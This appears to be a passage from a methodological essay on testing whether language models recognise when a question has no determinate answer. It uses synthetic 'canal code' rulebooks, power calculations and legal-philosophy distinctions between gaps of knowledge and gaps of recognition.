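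Its method is otherwise a good starting point. A program generates facts and rules at random, works out everything that follows from them, discards inconsistent rulebooks, and turns the rest into simple English. The tester can therefore check that neither verdict follows from a silent code. For a missing-fact code, the tester should run the program once with each possible reply from the owner and confirm that the verdicts are opposite. *LogiNumSynth* (2025) also checks each new rule or fact for conflicts as the program builds the problem.

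A long derivation also needs a check for shortcuts, since a model may be able to skip most of the twelve steps. *Certify What You Plant* (2026) addresses this problem for synthetic logic data.

Every canal code should also have the same number of rules, including chains that lead nowhere, so that a model can't guess the label from the apparent depth of the problem. A model could do this in ProofWriter, a widely used set of logic problems, where the answer is "unknown" for 69 percent of questions that need no reasoning steps and 3 percent of those that need five, according to *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026).

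### Measuring the likelihoods

The tester first asks for many one-word verdicts on each case and keeps the cases where the model is split, because the likelihoods in the example apply only to intermediate verdicts. The tester then collects fresh answers for the three tests, since some of the selected cases will have looked split by chance.

Each of the three tests has two possible outcomes, so there are eight combinations of results. The tester can count how often each code produces the combination in the example. If silent codes produce it 45 percent of the time, the tester should use 0.45 in Bayes' rule instead of the product 0.512, which assumes that the tests are independent.

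For the missing-fact codes, the tester should supply the owner's reply rather than wait for the model to ask. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, wrote logic problems with exactly one missing proposition and found that models had trouble identifying the right question even when they could solve the complete problem.

The example depends most on the number that the long-derivation codes would measure, and existing results suggest that this number could be much higher than 0.3. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested eight frontier models on whether statements followed from simple programs. Beyond ten steps, accuracy fell toward chance, mainly because models increasingly defaulted to calling statements unprovable. On a twelve-step canal code, the same tendency could make a model conclude that the code doesn't settle the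 question. Most of the models could write at most 64,000 tokens, and a larger limit might help. Longer texts also lowered accuracy when the number of steps stayed the same, so the tester should vary text length and number of steps separately and report a likelihood for each number of steps.

Inconsistency is the hardest explanation to plant because it comes from the model rather than the case. An intermediate verdict on an immediate-verdict code is clearly an error, like the one in the coin-toss case, but a capable model may make too few such errors to measure anything. That would suggest a prior well below 0.25 for inconsistency, at least with wording this plain.

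The direct question also needs careful scoring. *Reply to Anil Gupta, Matthew McGrath, Jamie Tappenden and Timothy Williamson* (Soames 2002) discusses how to respond to a case that a definition leaves open. McGrath holds that one should withhold judgment, while Soames would reject both the claim and its negation. Soames replies that this difference disappears if the person withholding judgment also recognizes that no further empirical information could decide the case. A tester should therefore accept "neither" or "I can't say" for a silent code only if the model adds that more facts about the flood would not help. Without that addition, the reply would fit the missing-fact code equally well.

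### How many cases are enough

Before relying on the rewording test, the tester should know whether rewording changes more verdicts than asking again does. Suppose rewording changes 15 percent of verdicts and the noise floor is the 8.3 percent that van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured. With separate cases for the two conditions, a standard approximation for the number of cases in each is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.204}{0.067^2} \approx 356$$

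or about 360. Here $p_1$ is 0.15 and $p_2$ is 0.083. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Smaller differences need far more cases. Telling 10 percent from 8.3 percent would take about 4,500 per condition.

A single repeat would change fewer than 8.3 percent of verdicts. If the noise floor measured with a single repeat were 5.5 percent, about 160 cases per condition would be enough. The tester should measure both rates by comparing one new answer with the same reference.

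Using the same cases in both conditions also usually reduces the number of cases needed. Miller (2024) shows in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that paired comparisons reduce the error whenever the two sets of scores are positively correlated. With a correlation of 0.3 between the changes in the two conditions, about 250 cases would be enough instead of 360.

Repeated questions about one case provide less information than the same number of questions about independent cases. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), an experiment on editing computer code, repeated each of 36 tasks 13 times. Because results for the same task were correlated, the experiment would have needed 2.4 to 12.4 times as many runs as it would if all runs were independent. The general factor is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of repeats and ρ is their correlation.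 If a tester writes ten versions of each of 36 canal cases and ρ is 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the 360 versions provide about as much information as 65 independent cases.

A flip rate is also informative only when the original verdict is fairly firm, as it should be for the immediate-verdict codes. For split cases, the tester has to compare the shares of yes answers instead, as described earlier.

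With 360 split cases for each code, a measured likelihood of 0.3 would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. In the worked example, lowering the 0.3 to 0.25 changes the probability of indeterminacy only to 0.66, and raising it to 0.35 changes it only to 0.61. This sampling error is small compared with the uncertainty about whether the likelihoods apply to moral questions.

### From codes to moral questions

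Tests often look better on clear examples than in practice. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* reports that, in a review of 184 studies, designs that recruited patients and healthy people separately tended to overestimate a test's performance threefold. The patients in such studies are often very sick and the others very healthy, so these studies leave out the difficult cases in between. Canal codes have the same defect, because each has exactly one reason for an intermediate verdict. A real moral question may omit a fact, require a long argument and contain a vague word at once.

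People may also try to fill a real gap. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) points out that when no rule covers a case, a court may reason by analogy from related provisions or from general principles, or it may dismiss the claim. The question about the canal keeper has no answer only because it excludes everything outside the keeper's code. A question about whether an amputation is permissible has no such restriction, so a model that keeps looking for analogies may be reasoning well.

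The silent code may also contain the wrong kind of gap. *Lagunas de conocimiento y lagunas de reconocimiento* (2006) discusses a distinction by the legal theorists Alchourrón and Bulygin between two reasons why someone can't apply a rule to a case. A gap of knowledge is a missing fact about the case, while a gap of recognition arises when the facts are known but a word in the rule is vague. The mid-series amputation looks like a gap of recognition, whereas the silent canal code has precise rules that don't cover the case. People consistently decline to judge a case that a definition plainly omits, as with "dommal", but they waver over "bald". A model could pass the test on silent codes by noticing that 50 lies between 10 and 100, but there is no such shortcut for "permissible".

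A tester could make the code more realistic by allowing keepers to flood a field "to save many houses", but the more closely the code resembles a vague moral question, the less certain its label becomes. An epistemicist would say that "many" has a hidden boundary and that the keeper is merely ignorant of it. The 2006 paper raises a similar objection against Alchourrón and Bulygin, arguing that because they regard vagueness as an epistemic problem, they have no good reason to stress the distinction between the two gaps.

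Models have also had far more training on moral questions than on invented canals. A trained default could make reasoning runs converge on one answer to an indeterminate moral question, even though runs on a silent code would not converge. Rewriting the same codes in moral language, with the keeper as a surgeon and the field as an arm but the rules unchanged, would help to detect this. If the likelihoods change a lot, the canal results are a poor guide to the amputation case.

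A failure would be easier to interpret than a success. If the three tests can't distinguish codes that give no answer from codes whose answer takes twelve steps to derive, even when every rule is stated, there is little reason to trust them on a moral question whose principles people dispute.
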